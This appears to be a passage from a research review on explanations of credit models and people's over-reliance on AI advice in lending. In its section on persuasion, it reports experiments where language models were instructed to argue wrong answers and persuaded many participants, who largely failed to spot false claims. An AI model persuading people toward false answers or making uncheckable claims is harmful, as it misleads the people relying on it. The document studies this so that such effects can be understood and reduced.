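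| Group | Followed the model when it was right | Followed the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% |
| Button chat | 90% | 87% |
| ECXAI | 85% | 85% |
| Agent | 87% | 93% |

These figures come from rounded averages and include decisions on which people agreed with the model from the start, but they still show that every group was poor at telling good advice from bad. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment on different ways of presenting AI support, measures people's ability to detect something separately from their general readiness to say it is there. In these terms, the explanations made people more willing to follow the model but no better at telling when they should.

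The model alone was right 70 per cent of the time, and none of the groups did as well, so extra reliance on it did no measurable harm to overall accuracy. Over-reliance would still matter to a bank, because it employs officers partly to catch the model's mistakes, and the agent's users caught only about 7 per cent of them.

### What happened to understanding and trust

Tests by He and colleagues give little support to the claim in their abstract that the conversational interface led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. Self-rated understanding did not differ significantly among the dashboard, the button chat and ECXAI.

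The more objective measure compared the three features each person named as their reasons with the SHAP ranking for the same prediction. The agent's users scored significantly lower than the other three groups with explanations, which scored about the same as each other. But the score reflects agreement with the model as well as understanding of it. An officer who knows that the model doesn't use the payment record, but thinks it should, would name the payment record and lose points.

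The clearest difference in trust was between people who had explanations and people who didn't. Participants rated how understandable and predictable the model seemed on a five-point scale, and Aishwarya reports averages of 3.18 for the control group, 3.67 for the dashboard, 3.78 for the button chat and 3.79 for ECXAI. Only the control group's differences from the other groups were significant. The thesis also found higher general trust in the model in the dashboard and button-chat groups. That difference was no longer significant in the 2025 paper, which adjusted for people's usual tendency to trust technology.

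### Whether an illusion of understanding is the cause

He and colleagues suggest that over-reliance comes from the illusion of explanatory depth, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil's term for people's tendency to think they understand how things such as bicycles and zips work. Their confidence collapses when somebody asks them to explain in detail. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a similar result for AI. Participants in a study by Chromik and colleagues felt that they understood a model after seeing explanations of it, but they predicted its decisions poorly.

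*Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) points out that an illusion of understanding exists only when what people believe they understand differs from what they actually understand. A test therefore has to measure both. He et al. collected ratings of understanding but did not ask participants to explain the model or predict its output, so they inferred the illusion from participants' reliance.

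Their other data are mixed. People who felt they understood the features better had a lower RSR (a correlation of −0.29) but were hardly more accurate (0.05), as expected if their sense of understanding was an illusion. However, people who scored well on the objective measure also had a lower RSR (−0.30), so knowing what the model relied on did not protect them from over-reliance. That may be because people who share the model's priorities tend to agree with it, even when it is wrong. The theory also has difficulty explaining the results for the agent's users, who over-relied the most even though their trust ratings were slightly, but not significantly, lower than those of the other groups with explanations.

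One part of the proposed chain has better evidence. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model accompanied seven types of chart, including SHAP and LIME. The explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, and the analysis suggests that trust rose because perceived understanding did. These ratings do not show whether people's trust was deserved.

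To test directly whether the illusion of understanding causes over-reliance, researchers could ask officers to rate their understanding after talking to the mediator. Half of them would then explain in writing how the model would treat another customer, and rate their understanding again. If the illusion does cause over-reliance, officers who discover how little they can explain should follow less of the wrong advice afterwards.

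### Fluency and effort

The agent's wording may also be a cause. GPT-4 wrote replies to each question, while the button chat used messages written in advance. Readers in earlier studies found language models' replies more plausible than templates, even when the models' replies were less accurate. But the agent's users also looked at different explanations. They opened charts of a feature's general effect about 4 times each, compared with about 14 times in the two scripted chats, and used SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if calculations more. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of this change in content.

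Some users also asked the agent for its own opinion, such as whether an application was creditworthy. An officer who gets the same recommendation from the model and the mediator may think two advisers agree, although the mediator's answer comes from the model's results.

Effort might matter too, because people who have spent several minutes examining a prediction may feel that they have checked it, or may be tired. The agent's users took almost twice as long as the dashboard group, for a base payment of £4 that the researchers had set for half an hour's work. They probably spent some of that time waiting, since each applicant required an average of 13 calls to the language model. But time alone is not a convincing explanation, because the button chat took 18 minutes longer than the dashboard without a significant change in RSR. To test the effect of wording, researchers could keep the agent's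 questions and findings the same and replace its prose with templates.

### Persuasion by conversation

A mediator that explains a refusal gives reasons for it, so it can persuade people even if nobody intended it to. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive a language model can be when it tries to persuade. In one experiment, 420 psychology students answered two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then received advice from an assistant on five of them. The last was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, and the assistant always recommended the wrong answer.

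A conversation of up to five minutes led 42 per cent of people to abandon their correct answer, compared with 17 per cent for a static message that only stated the wrong answer. The difference reflects the combined effect of arguments and dialogue, because the static message gave no reasons. A written page with the same arguments might have persuaded nearly as many people as the conversation.

The assistant's record on the four earlier questions affected people only if they learned the correct answers as they went along. Among those who had a conversation, the wrong advice persuaded the following shares:

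| Assistant's earlier advice | Participants saw the correct answers | Participants did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People became more wary of an assistant that had been wrong every time only if they received feedback. With feedback, however, they also became very likely to accept a false answer from an assistant that had been right until then. Officers who use a good credit model will be in the same position. If the model is right about most applicants, they will learn to trust it and will be less wary when it makes a mistake.

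Language models can also be more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy issues. AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received coaching.

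The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed largely unable to spot false claims. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

These results do not transfer directly to a mediator. Both teams instructed the AI to argue for a position, whereas a bank would instruct its mediator to explain a prediction. Policy opinions also have no correct answer to judge reliance against. The participants' inability to spot false claims probably does carry over, because an officer can check a statement about the model no more easily than they could check a statistic. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that decline would not help an applicant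 whose officer decides within minutes.

The findings give another reason for the mediator to make one small point at a time. A reply with six attributions, a counterfactual and some general remarks about lending may convince the officer because it makes so many claims. Short replies might reduce this effect, but the experiment limited length and speed together, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

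### Making people think before they follow

Sun divides remedies for over-reliance into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the AI is. Cognitive forcing is the first kind. In the version that *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes, people must make their own prediction before they see the AI's. He and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such techniques reduced over-reliance.

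Participants in He and colleagues' study also had to decide before seeing the advice, and those given explanations still over-relied on it. Deciding first is therefore not enough by itself to prevent over-reliance. It may still have made over-reliance less severe, but the study had no comparison group that saw the advice from the start.

Tim Miller's "evaluative AI" gives evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one, so that the person has to weigh the options. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach of recommending an answer and defending it, but warns that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

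ECXAI was inspired by this idea and did not reduce over-reliance. But it was a weak test, because participants still saw the model's recommendation, and the conversation compared their reasons with the model's instead of setting out the case for each decision. A stronger test would hide the score of 31 from the officer and present the reasons for and against a higher limit. This could suit an officer who has yet to decide, but it would not suit the applicant, who already has a score and wants to know where it came from.

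### Saying when the model may be wrong

A mediator could also state how uncertain the model is. According to earlier studies summarised in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), stating uncertainty can reduce people's reliance on language models. But relying less is not always more appropriate, because people may reject correct advice as well as incorrect advice.

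The loan experiment shows how reporting a model's confidence could mislead loan officers. He and colleagues deliberately picked cases according to the model's confidence. The model was right in two of the four high-confidence cases and two of the three low-confidence ones. A mediator that reported confidence would have warned officers about only one of the three errors, cast doubt on two correct predictions, and made the other two wrong predictions look more reliable. Ten selected cases can't show how often this happens in practice, but a bank should check the model's confidence against past outcomes before its mediator mentions it.

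A more useful warning would say in which cases the model tends to fail, for example that it often underrates applicants who have recently paid off loans. In a study by Chiang and Yin, cited by He and colleagues, a short tutorial on an AI's limitations reduced over-reliance. In the bicycle-rental experiment by Kruschel and colleagues, everyone learned beforehand that the model was imperfect and how large its average error was. They also practiced on cases, half of which the model predicted badly. This preparation may be why both groups beat the model, which no group in the loan experiment did. But seeing so many bad predictions could also have made people think the model was worse than it was.

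Feedback is the remedy with the clearest evidence from conversations, because Jones and colleagues assigned it at random, but it is hard to provide in lending. A bank may wait years to find out whether a customer repays, and it never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The bank could instead train officers on old loans with known outcomes, including some that the model got wrong. Given what happened with the assistant that had always been right, the training should teach officers where the model fails as well as how often.

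Mediators might eventually detect over-reliance as it happens. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) identifies five patterns in user behaviour linked to over-reliance, and presents them as a step towards detecting it in real time. If an officer was about to reverse a confident decision without checking anything, the mediator could ask what had changed their mind. Researchers would have to test whether the question improves decisions or only annoys people.

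Any remedy also needs testing on the people who will use it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the most effective support depends on the task, and recommends measuring whether people recover from the AI's errors instead of relying on measures of their confidence and trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, notes that many studies use crowdworkers and about a third use a simulated AI. A loan officer who has to answer for a bad loan may be more careful than a crowdworker paid five pence for each correct decision, or may follow the model more closely because it provides an excuse.

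The applicant cannot judge whether the model's prediction is right, but knows better than the model how many loans they have. Before explaining the 31, the mediator should show the six entries behind it and ask whether they are correct, which takes less than a minute.
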